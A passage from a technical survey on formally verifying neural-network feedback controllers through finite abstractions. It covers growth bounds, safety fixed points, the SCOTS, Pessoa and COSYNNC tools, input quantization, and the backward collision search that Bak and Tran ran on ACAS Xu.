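Convergence also depends on the region. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) defines δ-ISS on a *forward invariant* set, one that no trajectory leaves. For the good policy, [−1, 1] is such a set. Outside it, the actuator is at its limit, so the loop has the plant's slope of 1.6. Trajectories that start in [−1.5, 1.5] spend at most three steps outside [−1, 1] before entering it. Over six steps, the distance between two trajectories therefore changes by a factor of at most 1.6³ · 0.6³ ≈ 0.88. A model that takes six steps at once works on the larger interval,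 but its precision is 0.43 instead of 0.125, and it doesn't describe the five steps in between.

A network can also destroy convergence. The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u is incrementally stable, since the distance between any two trajectories with the same inputs halves at every step. If a network outputs u = −2x near zero, the loop there becomes x⁺ = −1.5x and nearby states move apart. A stability proof for the plant alone is not enough for the loop, because the network computes the inputs from the state and so gives the two trajectories different inputs.

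### Proving convergence for a trained network

A *Lipschitz constant* L of the policy π bounds how much π amplifies differences between states: |π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. If the plant multiplies state differences by at most a and input differences by at most b, the loop multiplies state differences by at most a + bL, so trajectories converge toward each other when a + bL < 1.

This test is useless for a plant that is unstable on its own. In the running example, a = 1.6 and b = 1, so the bound is never below 1.6. The policies u = −x and u = x both have L = 1, but the first gives a loop slope of 0.6 and the second a slope of 2.6. A Lipschitz constant has no sign, so it can be the same for a policy that corrects deviations and one that amplifies them. The useful quantity is the Lipschitz constant of the whole loop, with plant and network treated as one function.

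*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that no efficient algorithm finds such constants for arbitrary networks. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices quickly gives an upper bound, but it is usually loose unless training constrains the weights. It is loose even for the two-unit network of the running example, whose true constant is k. The layers have norms √2·k and √2, so the bound is 2k. Suppose this network controls the stable plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u with k = 0.4, so that the actual slope of the loop is 0.1. The true constant bounds the slope by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which proves convergence, but the product bound gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is too large to prove it.

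Lipschitz bounds are tighter when computed for a limited region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that integer programming can find exact local constants only for small ReLU networks, and that estimates from sampled gradients are not formal certificates. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes which values can reach each layer from the chosen region and uses them to narrow each neuron's range of slopes. In the example with k = 1, the first unit is always active on [−1, 1] and the second is always inactive, so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0 and the local bound equals the true constant.

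With several state variables, even an exact constant can be too pessimistic, because the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow for a while before it shrinks. A *contraction metric* measures distance differently, so that every step multiplies the distance by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to produce such a metric, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the shrinking condition for all pairs of nearby states in a forward invariant region. The condition needs no derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU controllers.

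Their test with a neural controller uses an inverted pendulum. A metric with constant weights certified no useful region, but the learned metric certified 88.6 percent of the region from which the pendulum provably reaches its equilibrium. Verification took 5.8 hours for only two state variables, while each of three systems without a neural controller took one to five minutes. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) takes a related approach, using a neural network as the Lyapunov function.

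A contraction metric also yields a value of ε, but converting back to ordinary distance can enlarge it. If the metric is always between c₁ and c₂ times the ordinary distance and the rounding error is r, the argument behind the precision formula gives ε = (c₂/c₁) · r/(1 − ρ). Keeping ε small therefore requires a very fine grid when c₂/c₁ is large or ρ is close to 1, even if convergence has been proved.

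### Bisimulation between two networks

Approximate bisimulation can also describe a relation between two networks, with no plant involved. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a given set. They merge the networks into one that runs both in parallel and subtracts their outputs in a final layer, then use reachability analysis of the merged network to bound the difference. They use this method to replace large aircraft collision-avoidance networks with smaller ones that are faster to verify.

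In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) instead groups the neurons within each layer. Neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, bias and total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Merging each group into one neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. Few networks have many such neurons, so an approximate version lets biases and total weights differ by up to δ. The error bound then grows quickly with depth, because each layer multiplies the accumulated error by 2*a* and adds a term proportional to δ. For a ReLU network, *a* is the largest layer width times the largest weight. With 20 neurons per layer and weights up to 0.5, 2*a* is 20, and over five layers the bound reaches about 168,000 times the added term.

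Neither relation implies that two closed loops behave alike. In the running example, the policies with k = 0.61 and k = 0.59 differ by at most 0.02 on [−1, 1]. With k = 0.61 the closed loop has a slope of 0.99, so the state shrinks, but with k = 0.59 the slope is 1.01, so the state grows until it leaves the safe set.

A bound on the output difference can still enter a closed-loop check as an input disturbance. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, put a smaller network in the loop, enlarge its output set to cover the original network's outputs, and use the enlarged set to compute reachable sets. This greatly reduced the verification time in an adaptive cruise control example. However, their formula enlarges the set by only half the largest difference, and a sound check must use the full difference. For example, if the smaller network always outputs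 0 and the original always outputs 1, the enlarged set is the interval from -0.5 to 0.5, which does not contain 1.

With that correction, the method also works on a finite abstraction. Under the good policy, the six cells between −1.5 and 1.5 have successors within 1.4 of zero. An input error of up to 0.1 cannot push the state out of these cells, so any network within 0.1 of the good policy on this interval is safe there for all time. This argument needs only one-way simulation. For a two-way match on [−1, 1], the input error is added to the rounding error. If the networks differ by at most 0.05, the condition becomes 0.6ε + 0.05 + 0.05 ≤ ε, and the smallest ε that satisfies it doubles from 0.125 to 0.25.

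## How Pessoa and SCOTS build the model and find the safe actions

Pessoa and SCOTS are programs that turn a plant's equations into a finite graph and solve the control problem on that graph. Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada introduced Pessoa in *PESSOA* (2010) as a tool for producing embedded control software that is correct by design. SCOTS followed in 2016. The two tools work in much the same way but relate the graph to the plant differently.

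### From a differential equation to edges

The user of SCOTS supplies a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, where d is an unknown disturbance whose size in each state variable is at most w. The user also chooses a box of states to work in, the width of the cells, a finite list of inputs and the sampling time τ. For each cell and each input, the program then follows four steps, which Rungger and Zamani, in *SCOTS*, set out as an algorithm:

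1. Simulate the undisturbed plant from the center of the cell for time τ, with the input held constant. Call the end point c′.
2. Take the radius r of the cell (half its width in each direction) and compute an enlarged radius r′ = β(r, u). Every state that the plant can reach from the cell lies in the box c′ ± r′.
3. If this box extends beyond the grid, draw no edges. The input then counts as unavailable in that cell.
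4. Otherwise, draw an edge to every cell that the box touches.

The function β is a *growth bound*. It limits how far a disturbed trajectory can be from the simulated one after time τ if the two start at most r apart. Reissig and colleagues prove that the following formula gives such a bound:

β(r, u) = e^(L(u)τ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(L(u)s) w ds.

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix L(u) bounds how strongly state variable j affects the rate of change of state variable i. It must be at least |∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ| off the diagonal and at least ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ on the diagonal. Because the diagonal bound has no absolute value, diagonal entries can be negative and the radius can shrink. These inequalities must hold wherever the plant can go within one sampling period. The first term of the formula carries the initial uncertainty forward, and the second adds the accumulated effect of the disturbance.

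Sampling dx/dt = 0.47x + 0.783u once per unit of time gives the plant of the running example, x⁺ = 1.6x + u. Here L is 0.47, and since e^0.47 ≈ 1.6, the growth bound is β(r) = 1.6r. Each cell has a radius of 0.25, which grows to 0.4. For the cell from 0.5 to 1 and u = −0.5, the center moves from 0.75 to 0.7, so the box runs from 0.3 to 1.1. A disturbance of up to 0.1 in the differential equation would add about 0.128 to the radius.

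The bound is computed separately for each state variable and each input, which can affect whether a problem is solvable. Reissig and colleagues demonstrate this on a vehicle with two position variables and a heading. An uncertain heading makes the position more uncertain only while the vehicle moves. In their grid, the position radius grows from 0.1 to about 0.124 when the vehicle drives straight at speed 0.9 for 0.3 seconds, but stays at 0.1 when the vehicle stands still. When they replaced the bound with its worst case over all inputs, the graph grew from 37.3 million to 43.3 million edges and the control problem no longer had a solution.

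SCOTS can also account for sensor errors of up to z. It computes the growth bound from r + z instead of r because the true state may lie slightly outside the reported cell. It then enlarges the resulting box by z because the next measurement may also be inaccurate.

The computed edges are only as reliable as the numerical solver. In the tool's manual, *SCOTS (0.2)*, Rungger (2017) warns that the program does not use validated numerics, so solver inaccuracies and rounding errors can affect the result. Rungger ran two solvers with five settings in total on an aircraft model and obtained the same 5.86 billion edges every time. This makes a solver error unlikely for that model but does not prove there was none.

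A wrong growth bound is a more serious error. The instructions for a packaged copy of the tool, *SCOTS*, suggest first setting the radius to zero to find out quickly whether a problem is feasible. In the running example, this would make the outermost cell look safe, because under u = −1 its center moves from 1.75 to 1.8, which is in the same cell. But no input can keep a state such as 1.9 safe. A table computed this way is useful for a trial run but does not guarantee safety.

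### Storing the edges

Pessoa, SCOTS and CoSyMA can all store the graph as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD). They number the cells and inputs and write the numbers in binary. The graph then becomes a function T(q, u, q′) of these bits, equal to 1 if input u leads from cell q to cell q′ and 0 otherwise. A BDD represents this function as a flowchart that tests one bit at a time until it reaches 0 or 1. It stores identical parts of the flowchart only once, which can save a lot of memory.

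The running example has eight cells and five inputs, {−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1}. Encoding the cell, the input and the successor in three bits each gives 512 combinations, and T equals 1 for 46 of them. Borri (2017) points out in *Formal Methods for the Control of Large-scale Networked Nonlinear Systems* that programs can operate on the compressed form without unpacking it. They can therefore intersect two sets of cells, for example, without listing the cells.

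However, Rungger and Zamani found that building the diagram added considerable computing time compared with the hash tables that CoSyMA offers as an alternative. Version 0.2 of SCOTS stores the edges in sparse matrices by default and keeps BDDs as an option for saving memory or writing custom algorithms.

### The safety fixed point

The search for the winning set starts with W equal to all cells that lie entirely inside the safe set. It then repeats one update until W stops changing:

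W ← {q ∈ W : some available input u satisfies F₂(q, u) ⊆ W}.

Here F₂(q, u) is the set of cells to which input u leads from q. Each update removes the cells from which the opponent can move the state out of W in one step, whatever input the controller chooses. The final W is the winning set. It is the largest possible because it contains every set S of safe cells in which each cell has an input that leads only to cells in S. W contains all of S at the start, and as long as it does, each cell in S has an input that leads only to cells in W, so the next update removes none of them.

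The *certified actions* of a cell q in the winning set are

C(q) = {u available in q : F₂(q, u) ⊆ W}.

This definition uses the final W because an input can look acceptable in an early round and fail later, when one of its successors is removed from W.

For the running example, the table lists the successor intervals for the positive half of the grid. The negative half is its mirror image.

| Cell | u = −1 | u = −0.5 | u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | Certified actions |
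|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.8 | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | −1, −0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 3.4 | −1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.7 | 2.4 to 3.2 | 2.9 to 3.7 | 3.4 to 4.2 | none |

The first round removes the outermost cells, because even u = −1 can take the state from the cell between 1.5 and 2 to 2.2. Inputs that lead into the removed cells are now ruled out: u = 1 in the cell from 0 to 0.5, u = 0 in the cell from 0.5 to 1, and u = −0.5 in the cell from 1 to 1.5. Each of these cells still has at least one input left, so the second round removes no cells and the winning set is W = [−1.5, 1.5], the most that whole cells can cover.

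If the actuator is weaker and the input list is only {−0.5, 0, 0.5}, the algorithm removes more cells. The first round again removes the outermost cells. The second removes the cell from 1 to 1.5, because the best input there still leads to the interval from 1.1 to 1.9. The third removes the cell from 0.5 to 1, whose best interval ends at 1.1. Only [−0.5, 0.5] remains, although an exact calculation shows that inputs of this size can hold any state up to 0.83. A disturbance also shrinks the winning set, to [−1, 1] with all five inputs and the disturbance of 0.1, because a state in the cell from 1 to 1.5 can then reach 1.528 even under full force.

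According to Rungger, SCOTS 0.2 keeps a queue of bad cells to avoid scanning every cell in every round, which would be wasteful on a large graph. The queue starts with all cells that are unsafe or have no available input. The program takes a cell from the queue, follows its incoming edges backward and deletes every cell-input pair that can lead to it. If a cell loses its last input, it joins the queue. In the example, the queue starts with the two outermost cells, and processing them reduces the number of cell-input pairs from 20 to 14. No cell enters the queue twice, so the running time is proportional to the number of edges.

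For safety problems, SCOTS stores all certified actions of a cell in the table, but for problems that require the plant to reach a target, version 0.2 stores only one input per cell. The formal definition of the controller permits every input in cells outside the winning set, because the guarantee is already lost there, but the program reports an error when someone queries such a cell. Other software that uses the table as a list of permitted inputs has to treat these cells as having no certified action.

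### Pessoa, CoSyMA and SCOTS compared

| | Pessoa | CoSyMA | SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First described | 2010 | 2012 | 2016 |
| Plants | linear, nonlinear and switched | switched and incrementally stable | nonlinear, with bounded disturbance and sensor error |
| Relation to the plant | approximate bisimulation or approximate alternating simulation | approximate bisimulation | feedback refinement |
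| Built-in specifications | stay in a set, reach it, reach it and stay, or do so within a larger safe set | safety, and reaching a target within a time limit | safety and reaching a target; since version 0.2 also reaching it while avoiding obstacles |

Only feedback refinement guarantees that the controller can work from the cell alone. The approximate relations also require a safety margin. In a Pessoa example with a wheeled robot, Borri notes that the target region the robot is guaranteed to reach is half a grid step wider than the specified one, and that the obstacles it is guaranteed to avoid are thicker by the same amount. SCOTS needs no such margin, because it counts a cell as safe only if the whole cell is safe.

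Pessoa runs from the Matlab command line and can simulate the closed loop in Simulink, Matlab's simulation environment. Its controllers are finite-state machines that users can convert into code for a digital processor. SCOTS is a C++ library that writes the controller to a file. A C++ program or Matlab can load this file to look up the inputs for a given state.

### Published case studies

The published examples are small by the standards of neural control, and their computing times are dated. In 2016, Rungger and Zamani compared the tools on a vehicle that must reach a target in a maze without hitting the walls. Pessoa's figures come from the earlier study of plants without stability assumptions and were measured on an older, slower processor. The last row describes an unpublished tool from the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, where Reissig and Weber worked.

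| Vehicle in a maze | Edges (millions) | Building the graph | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessoa | 34.0 | 13,509 s | 535 s |
| SCOTS | 37.3 | 100 s | 413 s |
| SCOTS, walls removed from the grid first | 19.0 | 53 s | 210 s |
| Munich tool | 28.4 | 2.33 s | 0.22 s |

Rungger and Zamani attribute Pessoa's slow model building to the parts that run in Matlab. The Munich tool was faster than Pessoa and SCOTS because it did not use BDDs and solved the problem with a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. SCOTS adopted this algorithm in version 0.2.

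The aircraft example is much larger. A DC-9 must descend from 55 meters and arrive close to the ground at a gentle sink rate, despite errors in its controls and sensors. The state is its speed, flight-path angle and altitude. Reissig and colleagues divided it into 210 × 210 × 210 cells, about 9.3 million, and used 20 inputs. Building the 9.38 billion edges took 674 seconds, and solving the problem took another 26. Rungger's 2017 version for SCOTS had about 8 million cells, with proportions chosen by an optimization procedure. This reduced the graph to 5.86 billion edges, which took between 233 and 1,036 seconds to build, depending on the solver. The example still needs 32 gigabytes of memory.

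Only one of the three case studies is a pure safety problem like the running example. It involves a DC-DC boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage. The controller can only open or close a switch, and it must keep the circuit's current and voltage inside a small rectangle forever. In the 2016 comparison, SCOTS built the graph in 18 seconds and found the winning set in 75. Pessoa took 479 and 65 seconds for the same steps with approximate bisimulation, and 934 and 91 seconds with approximate alternating simulation. CoSyMA, which avoids the overhead of BDDs, had a reported synthesis time of 8.3 seconds. The SCOTS manual uses square cells with sides of 0.0005 for this problem, which makes about 640,000 cells for a system with two state variables.

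### Which tools are in use now

Pessoa appears to be dormant. An undated entry in an online library of research tools, CPS-VO's *PESSOA*, lists it as inactive, while the library's entry for the newer tool, CPS-VO's *SCOTS*, lists that one as active. However, SCOTS shows few signs of further development. The manual for version 0.2 dates from March 2017, and the tool's home page, TUM's *SCOTS*, is now in the Technical University of Munich's web archive. That page describes SCOTS as a baseline implementation for other researchers to extend. The packaged copy includes the BDD library and can run in a Docker container, so users can skip most of the installation work.

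Researchers still use SCOTS, though. *CSymPlan* (August 2026) uses it to compute controllers for a robot arm when the obstacles are known in advance. When the obstacles can change during operation, the system recomputes the winning set as the arm runs, using pFaces, a tool for running such computations in parallel. The set of certified actions often contains several inputs, and the software picks the one that minimizes an objective function, such as the hand's distance from its target. If the current cell is outside the winning set, the arm holds its last certified position. The abstraction covers only the hand's position and velocity, because a grid over the positions and velocities of all seven joints would be far too large, so the guarantee does not rule out a collision between the elbow and an obstacle.

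Dionysos is a newer open-source option written in Julia. In *Dionysos.jl*, Calbert, Banse and colleagues (2024) argue that none of the earlier toolboxes can solve realistic problems with more than about three state variables. Their package supports both feedback refinement and memoryless concretization, and its cells can overlap or be ellipsoids. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses Dionysos to compute controllers for tasks that a user describes in ordinary language and a language model translates into temporal logic.

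### Adding a fixed policy to the model

Pessoa and SCOTS were built for synthesis, and neither has a place for an existing network in its input. To verify a policy with them, the user has to restrict the graph to the policy's own choices. Let U_π(q) be the set of all inputs that the policy π can produce somewhere in cell q. The safety update then becomes

W ← {q ∈ W : every u in U_π(q) is available in q and satisfies F₂(q, u) ⊆ W}.

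If the policy produces a single input from the list in each cell, the user can delete the edges of all other inputs and run the ordinary safety algorithm. This works for a network that receives only the cell, which is the kind of network the later tool COSYNNC was designed for.

If the policy can produce several inputs in one cell, the ordinary algorithm gives wrong answers, because it keeps a cell when at least one input is safe. Suppose a policy outputs −1 in one part of the cell from 1 to 1.5 and −0.5 in the rest. The ordinary algorithm keeps the cell because −1 is a certified action, but −0.5 can take the state to 1.9, where it can no longer be kept safe. The user therefore has to write a custom algorithm that requires every input the policy can produce in the cell to be safe, which SCOTS allows for graphs stored as BDDs. The algorithm also has to check explicitly that each input is available.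 SCOTS draws no edges for an input that can lead off the grid, and a statement about every successor is automatically true when there are no successors, so without this check such inputs would be counted as safe.

Most networks also produce values not on the list, such as −0.7 from the good policy at x = 0.7. The user then needs edges for the network's whole range of outputs in each cell, and neither tool can compute that range.

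## Verifying a policy that is evaluated once per grid cell

The simplest way to avoid computing a network's range of outputs in each cell is to put a quantizer in front of the network, so that it always receives the center of the current cell instead of the exact state. If c(q) is the center of cell q, the controller becomes

π_Q(x) = π(c(Q(x))).

Running the network once at c(q) now gives the only input the plant can receive anywhere in q. So the set U_π(q) contains a single value, and verification needs one box of successors per cell. The table shows the result for the positive half of the running example.

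| Cell | Center | Input, k = 1 | Successors, k = 1 | Input, k = 0.5 | Successors, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 to 0.55 | −0.125 | −0.125 to 0.675 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.05 to 0.85 | −0.375 | 0.425 to 1.225 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.625 | 0.975 to 1.775 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.75 | −1 | 1.4 to 2.2 | −0.875 | 1.525 to 2.325 |

With k = 1, the safety algorithm removes only the outermost cells and certifies the loop on [−1.5, 1.5], the largest set synthesis could achieve. With k = 0.5, the cell from 1 to 1.5 leads into the outermost cell, so the algorithm removes it in the second round. It removes the cell from 0.5 to 1 in the third round and the cell from 0 to 0.5 in the fourth, which leaves the winning set empty.

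### Why the size of the network hardly matters

The check uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, measured how much time this saves. They trained networks for a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose original rules fill a table of about two gigabytes. The networks take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The quantizer rounds each set of inputs to one of the 860,672 points of the table on which they trained the networks.

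Running a network on every grid point took 0.38 seconds on one processor core for a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 0.87 seconds for one with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons. ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes a network's internal computation, took 0.6 seconds to check a single property of the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one. However, ReluVal covers every real-valued input in the property's range, while enumeration covers only the 60 grid points in that range. The properties concern single outputs, such as a turn advisory when an intruder is close, so verifying them does not establish that the aircraft avoid each other.

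For closed loops, bounding the network over each whole cell can take a great deal of computation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports about 125 GPU-hours for one-step verification of a camera-based braking system controlled at 10 Hz, and 374 GPU-hours when the analysis spans three steps. Akinwande and colleagues report that the grid has 100 × 100 cells, so the one-step analysis took about 45 GPU-seconds per cell.

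### What has to run on the real system

The certificate holds for the quantized controller π_Q by the feedback refinement argument, which applies because π_Q depends only on the cell. It does not cover the original network π, which can still fail away from the cell centers. For example, the earlier network that outputs −1 at 1.25 and 0 at 1.4 is unsafe on its own, but with the quantizer the input at 1.4 is −1 and the state moves to 1.24.

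The deployed controller must therefore include the quantizer, with the same grid, cell centers and sampling period as in the check, and must reproduce the outputs that the check recorded. Floating-point rounding can make a network's outputs differ slightly across hardware, so Jia and Rinard recommend enumerating the outputs on the target implementation or an exact simulation of it. In their tests, the quantizer added about 2 percent to the network's running time. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses a related problem, the effect of finite-precision arithmetic on safety guarantees without a time limit.

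Quantizing a trained network changes how it behaves. The good policy brings the state of the running example to zero, but its quantized version cannot. Near zero, the quantized policy applies −0.25 on one side and 0.25 on the other, and the state keeps moving within 0.55 of zero. With grid cells of width h, this distance is 1.1h, so finer cells recover most of the lost precision.

Training with the quantizer in place can reduce the performance lost to quantization. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained policies for five simulated robots this way and matched the rewards of full-precision policies with 3 to 8 bits per input. When quantization lowered the rewards, input precision was usually the limiting factor. They didn't try to prove safety, and enumerating the inputs would not have been feasible. Their policy for Hopper, a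 one-legged robot with 11 inputs, needed 6 bits for each, which makes 2⁶⁶ possible combinations.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* also builds the quantizer into training, and its tool BBReach then computes reachable sets by querying the network once per cell. In one of the paper's examples, Polar, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error interval, needed an interval of ±0.98 at the third control step and ±4.47 at the fourth. BBReach avoids this error by using the network's actual outputs, so the only overestimation comes from the plant. It also merges adjacent boxes to keep their number from growing exponentially.

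### COSYNNC: alternating training and verification

*Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (Van der Velden, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, made the check part of training. The aim was to save memory. Earlier attempts to teach a network an existing SCOTS-style table had produced networks about as large as the table's decision diagram. Van der Velden instead trained a network by reinforcement learning and used a finite abstraction to find where it works. The tool, COSYNNC, is publicly available.

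COSYNNC quantizes both the state and the input. It offers two ways to encode the input in the network's output layer:

- A *labelled* network has one output neuron for each input on the list, and its value is the probability of choosing that input. At run time the controller takes the most probable one. These networks train well, but the output layer grows with the number of inputs.
- An *unlabelled* network has two output neurons for each input variable, which mark the ends of a range. During training the controller picks a random value from the range, and at run time it takes the midpoint, rounded to the input grid. The output layer stays small, but training is slow and the network can only explore neighboring inputs together.

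All four published case studies appear to use labelled networks, with two hidden layers of 8 or 12 neurons.

Training consists of simulated runs of at most 25 or 50 steps. If a run meets the specification, the algorithm raises the probability of each input in the state where it was used. If not, it lowers those probabilities, even for inputs that were good choices. For a safety specification, success in a short run is only a sign that the policy may be safe forever.

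After a number of runs, COSYNNC switches to verification. It evaluates the network at the center of every cell and computes successors for the chosen input only, which gives a *partial abstraction*. Write u_q for that input. For safety, COSYNNC applies the update for a fixed policy, with u_q as the only input in each cell. For reaching a target Z, it starts with W = Z and the set grows:

W ← Z ∪ {q : F₂(q, u_q) is non-empty and F₂(q, u_q) ⊆ W}.

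When the goal is to reach a target and stay there, the verifier first finds the part of the target where the network can keep the system, then the cells that lead to it. These cells together form the winning set, which guides the next round of training. New runs can start in cells where the network still fails, in failing cells next to the winning set, or at gradually increasing distances from the target.

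Van der Velden tested COSYNNC on four systems: a rocket that moves vertically against gravity, an unstable linear system with two states and two inputs ("MIMO"), the DC-DC converter circuit, and a unicycle that moves at constant speed and can only steer left, right or straight ahead. SCOTS solved the same problems on the same grids. The sizes of the winning sets are percentages of the grid.

| | Rocket | MIMO | DC-DC | Unicycle |
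|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reach target | stay safe | reach target | reach target |
| Cells | 20,301 | 10,201 | 40,401 | 642,663 |
| Winning set, network | 76.8% | 25.5% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Winning set, SCOTS | 76.8% | 25.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Network size (bytes) | 781 | 713 | 461 | 977 |
| SCOTS decision diagram (bytes) | 13,791 | 3,442 | 4,095 or 4,532 | 43,664 |
| Synthesis time, network | 2,842 s | 2,328 s | 1,394 s | 5,612 s |
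| Synthesis time, SCOTS | 179 s | 99 s | 380 s | 136 s |

The thesis gives two sizes for the converter's diagram. On the MIMO system, 25.5 percent is the entire safe set. The networks matched or nearly matched SCOTS on the three systems with two state variables, but on the unicycle the network lost about 15 percent of the winning set. Training took 4 to 41 times as long as synthesis with SCOTS.

The networks are 5 to 45 times smaller than the SCOTS diagrams. The difference would be even larger against a plain table that stores one input per cell. Packed into as few bits as possible, such a table would take about 7,600 bytes for the rocket and 161,000 for the unicycle. Refining the grid would enlarge the table but not necessarily the network.

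This comparison favors the networks, however, because a SCOTS diagram also records which cells are in the winning set and often stores several permitted inputs per cell. A network produces an output everywhere, including in cells where it has no guarantee, so a user who needs to know where the guarantee holds must store the winning set separately. Storing it in a second decision diagram increases the size of the unicycle controller from 977 to 53,409 bytes. A SCOTS diagram reduced to one input per cell needs 16,964 bytes.

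Van der Velden also trained a second network to recognize the winning set. For the three smaller systems, it classified 97 to 98.5 percent of the cells correctly and never placed a losing cell in the winning set. The two networks together took 922 to 1,242 bytes. On the unicycle, the second network classified only 70 percent of the cells correctly and wrongly placed 1.9 percent of all cells in the winning set, so it cannot serve as a safety check.

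COSYNNC's method for finding successors has a flaw that affects the rocket, the MIMO system and the converter. Because their dynamics are linear for each fixed input, COSYNNC computes the exact image of a cell instead of a surrounding box. It then adds an edge to another cell only if the image contains a corner of that cell or the image's center lies in it. An image 0.8 cells wide and 1.1 cells tall can overlap two cells without containing a corner of either, so the algorithm can miss an edge. A missing edge breaks the feedback refinement relation, so the winning sets for these three systems are not proved until someone repeats the check with a correct intersection test. The unicycle result does not depend on this test because it uses a growth bound.

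### Searching backward from collisions in ACAS Xu

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied quantization to a much larger closed loop. The prototype has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Every second, one network gives the aircraft it protects (the "ownship") one of five advisories: a weak or strong left or right turn, or no turn. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

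A collision here means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favor, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A failure under these conditions therefore cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

They quantized the positions, speeds and heading of the aircraft instead of the distance and angles that the networks receive. In these coordinates, each advisory moves the state by a linear map, which a program can reverse exactly. The search then runs backward from the collisions:

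1. Divide all collision states into small sets, each paired with an advisory that was active in the last second.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier.
3. Find the quantized cells that these earlier states touch, and run the networks once for each cell. Discard the cells where the output differs from the advisory in question.
4. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, a path leads from a valid starting point to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the remaining states.

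If every branch of the backward search runs out of cells, the quantized system is safe. The search saves work because it only visits states that could lead to a collision.

A path that the search finds is a failure of the quantized system, and the original networks might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore replay the encounter without the quantizer. If no collision occurs, they halve the cell sizes one after another and search again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a safety proof for the quantized system or with a collision in the original one. They argue that if a small ball of starting states follows the same advisories into a collision, the collision states it reaches have some volume, so sufficiently small cells will fit inside. A safety proof for the quantized system does not establish that the original networks are safe.

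The first attempt used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states. The search usually found a failure in under a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replay, without any refinement. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the intruder's way.

Many failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed. They proved the quantized system safe for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. This took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The quantized system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and this time they had to refine the cells before they found a collision in the original system too, at an ownship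 speed of 964.1 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Only 7 of 150 million simulated encounters with aircraft at different initial altitudes ended in a collision, and the fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second.

The safety proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at up to 1,200 feet per second each can cross the entire 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

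They also compared their method's running time with that of an earlier proof for a simpler collision-avoidance system. The earlier proof fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 processor-hours. With the speeds fixed at the same values, the quantized check of the larger networks took 60.6 seconds on their server, or about two processor-hours. But the earlier analysis bounded the outputs of the networks themselves, so it needed no quantizer in the deployed system.

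### Fewer regions and faster control

A uniform grid is wasteful when many neighboring cells receive similar inputs. The running example needs only two regions. If the controller applies −1 whenever x ≥ 0 and 1 otherwise, every state in [−5/3, 5/3] stays in that interval. A single constant input could not keep them there, because each step would stretch the interval by a factor of 1.6.

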